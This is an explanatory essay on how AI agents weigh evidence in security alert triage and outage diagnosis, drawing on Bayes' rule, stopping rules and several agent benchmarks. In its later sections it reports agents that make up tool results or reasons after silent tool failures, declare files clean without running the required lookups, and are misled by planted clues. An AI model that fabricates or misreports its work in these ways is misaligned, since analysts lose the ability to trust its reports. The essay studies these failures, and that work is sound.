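Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, whichever hypothesis is true, the sequential probability ratio test needs no more observations on average than any other test with error rates at least as low. The proof covers two precisely stated hypotheses. In the login example, "harmless" can count as one hypothesis because an empty search is equally likely whether the cause is a scheduled job or a faulty rule. If a result is more likely under one of these explanations than the other, the agent has to update the probability of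 each separately.

If a team accepts α = 10% and β = 5%, the limits are 9.5 and 0.056. A thorough search that finds nothing gives a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.95, or 0.105, which falls between the limits, so Wald's test requires more evidence. The cost threshold allowed dismissal on the same result because it applies to the chance that this particular alert is an attack, which is 1.2%. Wald's test also limits the share of real attacks that are missed. An agent that always dismissed alerts after such a search would miss 10% of real attacks, twice the rate the team accepts.

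The difference grows when attacks are rare. If only 0.1% of these alerts were attacks, the cost calculation would favour dismissing them all unread, which would make the false-negative rate 100%. A team that cares about that rate, perhaps because attackers would learn which alerts nobody reads, needs to limit it as well as set a cost threshold.

*Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) extends Wald's approach to queries sent to language models, each with its own price, delay and expected amount of evidence. Searches can be compared in the same way. If the alert is harmless, a thorough search moves the logarithm of the likelihood ratio about ten times as far towards dismissal, on average, as a narrow one. The thorough search can therefore be the better choice even if it costs several times as much.

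### Agents and the stopping rules

Current language models can do these calculations with the right tools. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested them on invented protein classes, for which the researchers could compute the correct probabilities. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they updated their beliefs without explicit reasoning. Models that reasoned step by step could calculate exact answers, and with code tools they came close even on problems that have no exact formula. However, the researchers had defined the underlying probabilities themselves, whereas a security team has to estimate its own.

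An agent can judge evidence correctly and still not stop at the right time. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents factual questions and a search tool that the researchers could make fail. Where the researchers recorded the agents' judgments, the agents called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions and usually kept searching until they ran out of steps. When the researchers made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer at that point, it was right on 114 of 284 questions, only one of which it answered when left alone.

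Instructions made some agents stop earlier, but often for the wrong reason. When the small model Qwen3-8B was told it could answer from memory, it answered before seeing any real result on 55% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures. Models only partly followed a written stopping rule or a stated price per search. The reliable remedy was to have the surrounding software enforce the rule by making the agent answer after it had judged five consecutive results useless. This raised every model's success rate when the tool was failing.

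The number five would not carry over to alert triage, because an agent learns little about a factual question from an irrelevant paragraph, while one thorough search that finds nothing can settle an alert. Putting the stopping rule in the software may carry over better. The position paper *Agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (2026) recommends this design, in which the language model need not reason by Bayes' rule because the program controlling it tracks the probabilities and calls another tool only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

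### Guessed likelihoods and dependent evidence

Most security teams would have to guess some of the numbers. Probably nobody has measured how often a particular log search misses an intruder, and a language model's estimate may be no better than the team's guess. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) applies Bayes' rule to forecasting and has a language model score how typical each piece of evidence would be under each outcome. It uses these scores as substitutes for likelihoods, not as true probabilities.

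Rough figures can be enough if the decision stays the same across their plausible range. The example assumes that the thorough search has a 10% chance of missing an attack, but an empty result would justify dismissal as long as that chance was below about 17%. Dismissal also remains right until the cost of a missed attack exceeds about 173 units. The decision is more sensitive to the chance that the search failed silently and returned nothing regardless of what the logs contained. If that chance is above about 8%, the probability of an attack stays over 2% and the agent should not dismiss the alert.

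*MoBayes* (2026), a system that questions patients about their symptoms, attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each answer. The further the confidence falls below 1, the less the answer changes the system's estimate, and an answer with almost no confidence has almost no effect. An agent could similarly give less weight to a search's result when it is unsure that the search covered the right data.

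Counting the same evidence several times is a more serious mistake because it makes weak evidence look strong. Multiplying likelihoods is correct only if each one is conditional on the earlier results. The second search in the example missed one in seven of the attacks that the first had already missed, which may differ from its miss rate across all attacks.

Suppose instead that the agent repeats the narrow search six times, with slightly different wording but on the same five minutes of logs. If it treats the six empty results as independent, it will calculate a 1.7% chance of an attack and dismiss the alert. If all six searches would miss the same traces, the correct figure is still 7.6%. MoBayes similarly treats a patient's answers as independent once the disease is known.

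*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reduces double counting by "tempering", which multiplies the logarithm of each likelihood by a coefficient. A coefficient of one-sixth would exactly correct for six copies of the same search, but it would discard most of the evidence from six searches of different systems. The agent must therefore still track which results share a source.

### When the true cause is not on the list

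Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the explanations being considered. If the true cause isn't one of them, a wrong explanation will still come out as the most probable, and sometimes as nearly certain. E. T. Jaynes gives an example in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft chapter of his textbook on probability. An inspector tests 50 parts from a machine that makes either one in six defective or, less probably, one in three. All 50 are defective. Bayes' rule makes the one-in-three rate almost certain, although a machine with that rate would hardly ever produce 50 defective parts in a row.

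Jaynes then adds a third possibility, with a prior of one in a million, that the machine has broken down and makes 99% of its parts defective. At first this changes nothing. As the defective parts accumulate, the odds on the one-in-three machine rise to about 10 to 1 after seven tests, then fall. After eleven tests, the breakdown is more likely than not. An inspector who stopped at odds of 4 to 1 would have settled on the one-in-three machine at the sixth test and missed the reversal.

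Jaynes could describe the broken machine precisely, but an agent may not know what it has left out. It can still reserve some probability for "something else", say 5%, and reduce the other priors in proportion. It must then guess how likely each result would be if something else were the cause. Suppose it chooses 0.5 for the thorough search that found nothing.

The agent then finds no matching entry in the server's list of scheduled jobs, which would happen only 1% of the time if a scheduled job were responsible. Finally, it tests the monitoring rule, which passes. A faulty rule would pass only 5% of the time. For simplicity, we assume that each result is certain under all the other explanations.

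| Explanation | Prior | Search empty | No matching job | Rule passes test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 9.5% | 1.1% | 4.3% | 19.1% |
| Scheduled job | 66.5% | 74.6% | 2.9% | 12.7% |
| Faulty rule | 19.0% | 21.3% | 81.6% | 18.1% |
| Something else | 5.0% | 3.0% | 11.3% | 50.2% |

Without the reserve, the final probabilities would be 38% for an attack, 36% for a faulty rule and 25% for a scheduled job. The agent would be choosing among three explanations that all fit the evidence badly. With the reserve, the most probable answer is a cause the agent has not considered. The agent should escalate the alert either way, but with the reserve it can also warn the analyst that none of the usual explanations fits well.

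The reserve can also affect whether an alert is dismissed. After the empty search, an attack has a probability of 1.1% and "something else" 3.0%. If more than about 30% of unlisted causes were as harmful as an attack, the total risk would exceed the 2% threshold. But too large a reserve causes unnecessary escalation. If an agent set aside 10% and treated all of it as dangerous, it would put the risk at about 7% after the same search and escalate the alert, even though it had found nothing wrong.

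People tend to reserve too little probability for causes they do not spell out. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) asked 59 doctors about a young woman with abdominal pain. Doctors who saw two named diagnoses gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Others saw three more diagnoses by name, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) describes the same pattern in diagrams of what can go wrong in a system. When someone removes branches from the diagram, people do not move all of those branches' probability to "all other" causes.

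Naming more possibilities also changed what people decided to do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with fever and headache to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a head scan, compared with 32% when it listed four more serious conditions as well. A longer list of causes might likewise lead an agent to run a search it would otherwise skip.

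But naming a possibility can also make it seem too probable. In another experiment, four groups of doctors each judged a different outcome for the same heart-attack patient. The outcomes were mutually exclusive, yet the average estimates added up to 164%. A security team's records are a safer basis than intuition for deciding how much probability to reserve for unlisted causes. If 5% of its past alerts turned out to have causes that were not on the list at the time, 5% is a reasonable starting point.

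## Fixing on the first explanation in root-cause analysis

Premature closure is easy during an outage because the first plausible explanation is often a symptom. Many large websites run as microservices, which are small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. In an online shop, for example, a new release of one program might flood the database with requests and make the payment page time out. The search page and stock list use the same database, so they also slow down, and all three raise alerts. The program with the faulty release may raise none, because its own requests go out normally. An investigator who starts with the most prominent alert is therefore looking several steps away from the fault.

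Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, measured how much this distance matters. They took 500 faults from a test version of a train-booking application and mapped how each one spread to the program that raised the alarm. An agent called ThinkDepth.ai then investigated every fault twice, once using the model Qwen 3.5 Plus and once using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Steps from fault to alarm | Correct with Qwen | Correct with Sonnet |
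|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.5% | 88.2% |
| 3 | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| 4 | 66.0% | 96.8% |
| 5 | 57.1% | 85.7% |
| All faults | 79.2% | 90.0% |

Distance hurt the weaker model's performance much more than the stronger one's. The five-step group seems to contain only about 21 faults, so its figures are rough.

In one failed run, the agent reached the faulty program around its 37th step but did not look at that program's metrics. It then rechecked the symptom and named the affected program as the cause.

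### A study of 48,000 diagnoses

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran 48,000 simulated diagnoses to study how language models go wrong in root-cause analysis. They used 152 faults from the application MicroSS and 148 from Online Boutique, a demonstration shop. To test reasoning rather than data handling, they ran standard anomaly detectors over the logs, metrics and traces and gave the models the resulting alerts. The models also received a map of which programs called each other and which machines they ran on. Each model had to name three likely causes in order, giving the location, the type of fault and the route to the symptoms for each.

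The six models were all open ones that a company could run on its own computers. They ranged from Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, to Command R+, with 104 billion. The researchers compared three ways of working:

- In the single-pass baseline, the model received all the alerts and the whole map and answered without using tools.
- In ReAct, the model alternated between reasoning and tool calls, such as looking up a program's neighbours on the map.
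- In Plan-and-Execute, the model wrote a plan, carried out the steps and revised the plan as results came in.

One model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, could not call tools and did only the single pass.

Qwen 3 32B did best, but its three answers included the right location and type for at most 36% of the MicroSS faults and 9% of the Online Boutique faults. Random guessing would have scored 6% and 0.4%. The two agent designs seldom named the cause more accurately than the single pass, although they helped some of the larger models trace a valid route through the system.

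Removing the trace-based alerts often improved the answers. The researchers saw models focus on which programs had called which and overlook other connections, such as two programs sharing a machine. Traces were also numerous and noisy, so they could bury a rare but important alert.

### What the anchoring label measures

Riddell and colleagues built their list of reasoning failures by reading 30 outputs, drafting labels, and refining them over seven rounds of 20 more outputs each. The final list has 16 labels in three groups.

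| Group | Failures |
|---|---|
| Procedural | Failing to update a belief; treating an imagined tool result as real; excessive speculation; repetition or stalling; arithmetic errors |
| Specific to root-cause analysis | Misreading a metric; blaming the component that reported a symptom; blaming one copy of a program without evidence specific to it; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
| General | Inventing evidence; getting the order of events wrong; claiming unsupported causes; relying on insufficient evidence; anchoring; logical fallacies; self-contradiction |

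GPT-5 then applied the labels to 3,073 transcripts. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of these, and the team reports an agreement score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

The anchoring label is for a model that "fixates prematurely on one hypothesis and neglects exploration of alternatives". The judge was to apply it when a model had a chance to explore but offered fewer than two reasonable alternatives and went straight to a definite cause. Despite its name, the label is closer to premature closure than to anchoring. The label "failing to update a belief" is closer to anchoring, because it covers a model that keeps a claim after a later result contradicts it. The anchoring label also relies heavily on the judge's discretion, because every model had to name three causes and the judge had to decide whether the second and third were serious alternatives.

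Four failures were associated with the largest drops in accuracy: anchoring, repetition or stalling, arbitrary choice of evidence, and not updating a belief. When the judge found any one of them, accuracy was at least 15 percentage points lower for the fault's location, its type, and both together.

These are correlations, and a hard fault could make a model both fix on one idea and get the answer wrong. The researchers did not test whether making models consider more alternatives raised accuracy. Hindsight may also have inflated the figures, as it inflated the physicians' counts of biases in the study by Zwaan's team. The judge was instructed to treat the true cause as context only, which suggests that it could see that cause.

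Such correlations can be misleading. For example, runs that blamed the component reporting a symptom were more often correct. Riddell and colleagues explain that a run counted as correct if any of its three causes was right, but was labelled as making this mistake if any of the three was badly argued. Models often strained to come up with a second and third cause.

Like anchoring, stalling predicted failure, so the study does not support simply telling agents to investigate for longer. The link is partly due to how stalling was defined, since the label applies only when repetition held up the analysis or led the model to skip checks. Some small models also broke down. Qwen 3 4B, for example, hit an error, such as running out of steps, in 87.3% of its Plan-and-Execute runs.

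### Results for newer models

The models in Riddell's study were small and are now old. Lu and colleagues used newer ones and examined all 154 of the ThinkDepth.ai agent's wrong diagnoses, 50 with Sonnet and 104 with Qwen. In 42% of Sonnet's failures and 32.7% of Qwen's, the agent accepted the most prominent anomaly without checking whether it was a cause or a symptom. Although this error made up a larger share of Sonnet's failures, it occurred in fewer of Sonnet's runs, about 21 of 500 (4.2%) compared with about 34 of 500 (6.8%) for Qwen.

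More often, the agent misread what a measurement meant, for instance by confusing the program that made a call with the one that received it. Such misreadings occurred in 86% of Sonnet's failures and 61.5% of Qwen's. In many failed runs, the agent also claimed that the fault had passed between two programs without checking the traces for that connection. As with the medical students, some of what looks like fixation may come from missing knowledge, because an agent that misreads the direction of a call has no reason to doubt its first explanation.

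The study's results are also mixed on whether agents stop too early. Designs that allowed only a short investigation did worse. With the same Qwen model, OpenRCA, which answered as soon as it could, averaged 6.4 rounds of tool calls and was right 46.6% of the time, while ThinkDepth.ai averaged 44.7 rounds and was right 79.2% of the time. Within ThinkDepth.ai, however, failed runs were longer than successful ones, averaging 50.7 rounds against 43.1 with Qwen and 38.2 against 30.5 with Sonnet. Agents need enough rounds to investigate, but a long investigation may only mean that the agent is making no progress.

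Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) provide experimental evidence in *SREGym* that an irrelevant anomaly can mislead an agent. They set up 90 failures in live systems and ran each agent three times on every failure, with and without unrelated disturbances such as a program that crashes and restarts by itself. The disturbances lowered the share of correct diagnoses from 72.6% to 62.6% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and from 70.0% to 59.3% for Codex with GPT-5.4. The Stratus agent's share fell by 10 percentage points with Sonnet 4.6 but by only about 2 with a weaker model, Kimi K2.5.

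Judging by the transcripts, this happened because the agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure they had to explain, even when it was one of the planted disturbances. In several runs they found evidence of the real cause but set it aside because it was unrelated to the disturbance. But on the 13 problems with failures new to this benchmark, Claude Code did better with disturbances (51.3%) than without them (38.5%). Each figure comes from only 39 runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

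Some of the failures had two interacting causes, and on these the agents made the error that radiologists call "satisfaction of search". In one type, a brief overload sets off a flood of repeated requests that continues after the overload has passed. No agent identified both the faulty retry settings and the shortage of computing power that together caused the collapse. In one run, Codex found the shortage and then dismissed the retry settings as a side effect.

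### Having the evidence and missing the cause

An agent can also repair a system without knowing what was wrong. In Clark's tests, repairs succeeded in 22–62% of runs where the first diagnosis was wrong, depending on the agent and the conditions. A restored service is therefore weak evidence that the agent found the cause.

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, studied the gap between repairing a fault and identifying it. They simulated 60 organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault, so they knew the result of every possible experiment. Agents based on seven language models could raise, lower or block genes and watch three visible traits before naming the fault and then proposing a repair. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 medium-difficulty organisms but named the right fault in only 55% of them.

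In 43 organisms, a fault other than the real one could explain the first symptoms, but some experiment could rule it out. The agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of their sessions on these organisms, yet only 30% of those sessions ended with the right diagnosis. Agents ran a median of 16 more experiments after first seeing the deciding evidence, so stopping too soon was not the main problem. Among sessions by the same model, those with more experiments than usual were right 26% of the time, compared with 29% for those with fewer.

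The researchers gave all seven models the same records of past sessions to find the weak point. The models chose the correct cause 88–100% of the time when the records included the two rival causes and the result each predicted for every experiment, but only 51–74% of the time when they had to work out the predictions themselves. They could compare the likelihoods used in Bayes' rule but had trouble estimating them. When both causes predicted practically the same result, the models recognised that the result was uninformative in only 30–53% of answers, because they usually picked whichever prediction was slightly closer.

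Agents that had both raised and lowered the activity of the true cause were right 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that had changed it in only one direction. Seeing the effects of both changes may make the evidence easier to interpret, or agents that already suspected the right cause may just have tested it more thoroughly. An outage investigator could make a similar comparison by rolling back the new release, checking whether the database recovers, and then restoring the release for a small share of traffic.

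The result concerns invented genes rather than servers, but it suggests why an agent can have the right log entry and still blame the wrong program. Before the entry can change the diagnosis, the agent has to work out what the log would contain if the release were at fault and what it would contain if the database were.

### Changing the order of the evidence

A model that weighs evidence correctly should reach the same conclusion whatever order the evidence arrives in. Alerts often arrive in an order that has little to do with cause, since a sensitive monitor may go off before a more relevant one.

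Several experiments have found that the order in which language models receive information affects their conclusions. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave a language model and a standard statistical model the same observations in different orders. Only the statistical model always reached the same final estimate. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed one piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among neutral items. In four of the models or settings tested, the evidence moved the stated belief further when it came first. *Ask WhAI* (2025) found that the belief of an agent playing a paediatrician in a diagnosis depended on the order in which it consulted agents playing specialists.

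*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that models given evenly balanced evidence stayed closer to their prior belief when the supporting evidence came first. Their belief usually changed little after step-by-step reasoning, so the reasoning may often have justified a view they already held. Rewordings of a single document were often nearly as persuasive as separate documents. An agent with this weakness could count one log entry several times if it appeared in an alert, a ticket and a summary.

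In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a setup closer to a real investigation. They split 1,050 published medical cases into about 26 observations each and revealed them one at a time. After each observation, the model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses, which ended the case. Three other language models had marked the point at which the evidence first ruled out all but one diagnosis. The researchers shuffled the observations before this point and kept the rest in their original order.

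Shuffling the evidence changed the outcome in 29.0–52.9% of comparisons, depending on which of the nine models was tested. Premature closure explains part of this, because a model that answers early has seen different evidence in each order. The seven models also tested with a reasoning mode answered 24.6–99.1% of cases before the evidence was sufficient when that mode was off. But many outcomes still differed when the model waited in both orders until it had seen the same sufficient evidence. At that point, the probabilities it gave to the ten diagnoses were nearly the same in both orders, so the order seems to have affected how the model used those probabilities more than the probabilities themselves.

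Reasoning before each decision made premature answers more common. With reasoning on, the seven models answered too soon in 94.1–99.7% of cases. Without it, some of the larger models kept waiting after the evidence was sufficient, or never answered.

The evidence that order matters is weaker for outages. Riddell and colleagues gave their models the same alerts either chronologically or grouped by component. Significant differences in accuracy were fairly uncommon, and the better arrangement varied by model.

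### Planting a misleading clue

Feng and colleagues added an observation that pointed to a wrong diagnosis to 318 of their cases. They wrote a weak and a strong version of each observation and tested each version at the same point in the case. When added early, the strong version lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than the weak one. Models that saw the strong version still believed more in the wrong diagnosis after seeing all the original evidence.

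Some of this shift is reasonable, because a rational investigator would also give more weight to a stronger clue. The shift is harder to defend once earlier evidence has ruled out every other diagnosis, yet even clues that arrived after that point misled models. The medical students in Al Essa's experiment were likewise less accurate whether the misleading finding came early or late.

In outage work, the early clue is often a colleague's theory. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) studied 12 incidents with driverless mining trucks. The person reporting the fault sometimes suggested a cause. In one case, a single agent that read the whole report followed a misleading theory. In another, the researchers' own system showed the reporter's theory to only one of several separate AI analysts, and only that analyst produced a fully correct explanation.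 Two cases prove little, but they illustrate how an agent can be misled if it trusts every theory and can miss what experienced operators know if it never sees their theories.

The size of these effects depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tests one well-known effect, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate, in 2,430 versions of the same experiment. The versions differ in the model, the instructions, the way the number appears and the treatment of outliers, and the results show that such choices can lead to different conclusions. Feng's figure of 26.7 points applies to the cases and models in that study, and an outage agent could be much easier or harder to mislead.

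### Agreement between repeated runs

One apparent safeguard is to run the same agent several times and trust a conclusion that recurs. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked inside a model to see whether repeated runs had settled on a course before they finished. They ran an agent based on Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 general-knowledge questions. The task was question answering rather than triage, and it required the agent to search for documents and combine facts from them.

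At each step, a language model holds its working information in long lists of numbers called hidden states. Mehta and Datta compared these lists between runs of the same question. For n runs with hidden states h₁ to hₙ at a given step, their measure is the average similarity over all pairs:

similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. The researchers measured how steady the agent's behaviour was by dividing the standard deviation of the step count by the mean. Runs of 12 and 13 steps count as steady, unlike runs of 5 and 25.

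Questions with more similar hidden states at step 4 had steadier runs, with a correlation of −0.35 between similarity and variability. This accounts for about 12% of the variation between questions. The researchers scanned 55 combinations of step and layer to find this correlation, but it remained significant after they corrected for the number of combinations. Similar correlations appeared in two other models and on a second set of questions.

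Much of the link arises because runs that retrieve similar documents have similar hidden states and behave similarly. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted steadiness better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63, and once the researchers controlled for it, the hidden states added no significant predictive power. On hard questions, the link was close to zero (−0.02).

The measure also did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Average similarity was 0.903 for the 62 questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 for 21 that it usually got wrong while mostly repeating the same answer. But some of those 21 "wrong" answers may have been right in different words, because the marking seems to have been strict. Accuracy was 70% when an answer had to contain the expected wording, but 92% for the standard agent in a later experiment that also accepted partial matches.

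In that later experiment, Mehta and Datta told the agent at step 3 to commit to a strategy. Its runs varied 28% less than when it received neutral text of the same length, but it was no more accurate.

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gives more direct evidence on agreement. Researchers gave language models a graduate economics exam in five separate rounds, with and without a red herring in the questions. The red herring sharply reduced both accuracy and correct reasoning, but the models repeated their answers across rounds almost as consistently as before. They also gave a full explanation almost as often, in 92.4% of responses compared with 93.2% without the red herring. A reader could not have identified the wrong answers from either the consistency or the presence of a full explanation.

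Agreement between runs therefore does not show that a conclusion is sound. Ten runs share the same model, the same alert and often the same search results, so they can share a mistake. If the night-time alert mentions an audit, all ten might blame a scheduled script without checking the server's list of jobs, so someone still has to check that list even when the runs agree. Disagreement is more useful because it shows that the agent has not settled the matter, and Mehta and Datta suggest giving such cases more evidence or review.

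## Treating an empty search as proof of safety

An agent that finds no trace of an attack may conclude that no attack took place. An empty result supports that conclusion only to the extent that the search would likely have found an attack if there had been one. This is why only the thorough search in the night-time login example justified dismissing the alert.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give a strict version of this condition. A missing record justifies a definite "no" only if the evidence is complete for some scope, S(E), and that scope contains everything the question asks about, S(q):

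S(q) ⊆ S(E)

In their example, someone asks whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. If the phrase is missing from a complete index of the conference's titles, the answer is no. If it is missing from a complete index of the main track, the answer is unknown, because the paper could be in another track. The answer is also unknown if the phrase is missing from the top 20 results of a keyword search.

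Security logs rarely meet the strict condition, because no set of logs covers everything an intruder could do. An agent usually has to settle for a search that would probably have found an attack, so it needs to check which machines, hours and kinds of event the search covered.

### Why a search can come back empty

Suppose the agent looks for files that the administrator's account copied after the 2:40 login, and the search returns no records. The account may have copied nothing, but the agent would see the same output if the search had missed the records. The alert may give local time while the log database uses another time zone, so the agent searched the wrong hours. The file server may send its login records to the central database but not its file records. The logs may spell the account name differently from the alert. Or the query may have failed and the tool returned an empty list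 instead of an error.

*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) calls this kind of problem a silent failure. The tool call appears to succeed, but the information is inadequate for the task and nothing warns the agent or the user. For example, a tool might return only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as "the records".

*SilentProbe* (2026) documents silent failures in commercial APIs. One vendor's API accepts "full_time" and "contract" as job types. If an agent asks for "freelance" or "internship", the API returns zero rows and a success status code. Across four vendors, 19 of 32 altered requests failed silently when the API described its accepted values only in prose, and none did when the values were in a form that software could check. A log search could fail in the same way if an agent asked for "logon" events and the database recorded them as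 "login" events.

### When nothing signals the failure

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents reported tool failures honestly when the tool's response signaled them. Depending on the prompt, agents gave a value the tool had not returned, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, almost all of which involved failures that the response did not signal. Adding one sentence to the prompt to name a failure state reduced these dishonest answers about tenfold.

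*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that the type of fault had more effect on whether agents made up answers than the choice of model did. Agents tended to admit they had no answer when a tool refused a request, but when it returned partial data, they confidently made one up in up to 38% of runs. They usually accepted the bad data the first time they saw it, before they had any reason to retry.

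An error signal can't solve the whole problem for log searches. As *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out, a search tool cannot detect that it has failed. For example, a search of the wrong hours runs without producing an error.

Sometimes the agent runs no search at all. Elastic, which sells software for searching and securing logs, tests language models on a simulated intrusion and records every tool call. Some models declared a file clean or malicious without looking it up on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. Elastic caps the score at 6 out of 10 if the model skipped required tool calls, however plausible the answer sounds.

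### The ALERT-BENCH experiment

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, studied what agents do after empty searches in alert triage. They built a benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, from four days of recorded network activity that included a multi-stage attack. They replayed the records into Wazuh, which collects logs and raises alerts, and kept the original times and machine names so that agents could search the activity around each alert. The test sample contained 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attack-related.

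Each investigation began with only one alert. The agent could list related alerts, search for a username or network address, count alerts over a period, and look for spikes or rare combinations. It then had to escalate or dismiss the alert. The researchers labelled an alert as attack-related if it matched a known attack event in the recordings, and they hid the labels until scoring. They recorded failed queries separately from successful queries that found nothing.

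The study compared five ways of organising the same model, GPT-4.1 (April 2025). The model investigated every alert once under each approach, for a total of 6,235 investigations.

| Approach | How it works | Tool-call limit | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few tool calls, then answers | 3 | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next call | 5 | 116 (51.6%) |
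| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote | 15 | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its decision | 7 | 115 (51.1%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then asks and answers checking questions | 10 | 158 (70.2%) |

The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine follow from the percentages and totals that Tsegai and colleagues report.

The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks. It also used the fewest tokens (units of text), about 5,100 per alert, compared with about 33,400 for Chain-of-Verification. The approaches often missed different attacks. All five missed 26 attacks, but at least one of them escalated each of the other 199. A team that escalated an alert whenever any of the five did would have missed only those 26 attacks (11.6%), but would also have raised 143 false alarms.

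### Empty results and missed attacks

The agent was much more likely to wrongly dismiss attack alerts when none of its searches returned records. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Approach | Attacks dismissed when no search returned records | Attacks dismissed when at least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 80.0% (44 of 55) | 27.6% (47 of 170) |
| ReAct | 98.6% (69 of 70) | 30.3% (47 of 155) |
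| Self-Refine | 96.2% (50 of 52) | 37.6% (65 of 173) |

ReAct missed 25 more attacks than Direct-Prompt, and the whole difference came from investigations that found no records. Although ReAct could make more tool calls, more of its investigations found none, and in those cases it dismissed all but one of the attacks.

Across the five approaches, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records. Of these, 211 (18.4%) were attack-related, about the same share as in the whole sample (18.0%). By Bayes' rule, the agents' searches were about as likely to come back empty for an attack as for a harmless alert, so an empty result was almost no evidence of whether an alert was an attack.

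This may be because most of the attack alerts came from an intruder probing a website, and a single probe can leave only the log line that raised the alert. A search for related activity then finds nothing even though the attack is real. Tsegai and colleagues warn about this in the instructions for AIDA, the triage system they built after the study.

Dismissing alerts after an empty search still looked successful. It was right 937 times out of 1,148, because most alerts were harmless. The weakness was visible only in the attack alerts. Agents dismissed nearly all the harmless ones whether or not they found records, and the dismissal rates differed by at most 2.8 percentage points.

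Agents escalated attacks less often as more of their searches came back empty. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attacks when every query returned results, but only 11.9% after two empty results. Self-Refine's rate fell from 84.2% with no empty results to 49.1% after two and 18.6% after three or more. A second empty result may add little evidence of safety if both queries cover the same data.

An agent that gets an empty result can try a wider time window or another spelling of the account name. According to *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, one useless result is weak evidence that a source has failed, because a reworded query may succeed. But an agent that never gives up on a source will use up its whole budget on sources that contain nothing useful.

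These results are correlations. Tsegai and colleagues did not give an agent the same alert with and without records, so the attacks that left few records may have been harder to recognise for other reasons. Empty investigations also account for only part of the problem, since in 391 of the 602 missed cases at least one search returned records and the agent still dismissed the attack.

### Effort before dismissing and escalating

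Because a dismissed alert usually gets no further review, agents should investigate at least as thoroughly before dismissing an alert as before escalating one. Agents using the five approaches did not consistently do this. Depending on the approach, they made 0.86 to 1.25 times as many tool calls before a dismissal as before an escalation.

Four of the five approaches also had fewer successful searches before a dismissal, counting only those that returned records.

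| Approach | Successful searches before dismissing | Successful searches before escalating |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| Self-Refine | 1.35 | 1.61 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 1.68 | 2.55 |
| Self-Consistency | 2.84 | 3.66 |

Direct-Prompt showed no difference. The figures for Self-Consistency are higher partly because it investigates each alert three times.

On average, ReAct dismissed an alert after less than one successful search. It made about as many tool calls whether or not it dismissed the alert, so this does not mean it stopped early. More of the calls before a dismissal found nothing. An operator who counted only tool calls would miss this difference, so a log of agent activity should also record how many calls returned evidence.

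### What the rule names give away

Tsegai and colleagues list the monitoring rules that produced the 1,247 alerts, and the list reveals a weakness in the benchmark.

| Monitoring rule | Attack alerts | Harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Web server 400 error | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated 400 errors from one source | 33 | 0 |
| Encrypted connection set up | 3 | 273 |
| Successful email login | 0 | 433 |
| Generic intrusion-detection event | 0 | 275 |
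| Antivirus database update | 0 | 25 |
| 14 other rules | 2 | 16 |

A 400 error means the web server rejected a request, which happens often when a scanner guesses at page names. The two web-error rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless alerts. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would run no searches, raise no false alarms and miss five attack alerts.

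Tsegai and colleagues summarise performance with the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. With TP for attacks escalated, FP for harmless alerts escalated and FN for attacks dismissed, the program would score:

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) = 440 ÷ (440 + 0 + 5) ≈ 0.989

This is calculated from the table and is not a result the researchers report. The best of the five approaches scored 0.744, and AIDA scored 0.958. The program would miss 2.2% of attacks and send 17.6% of alerts to analysts.

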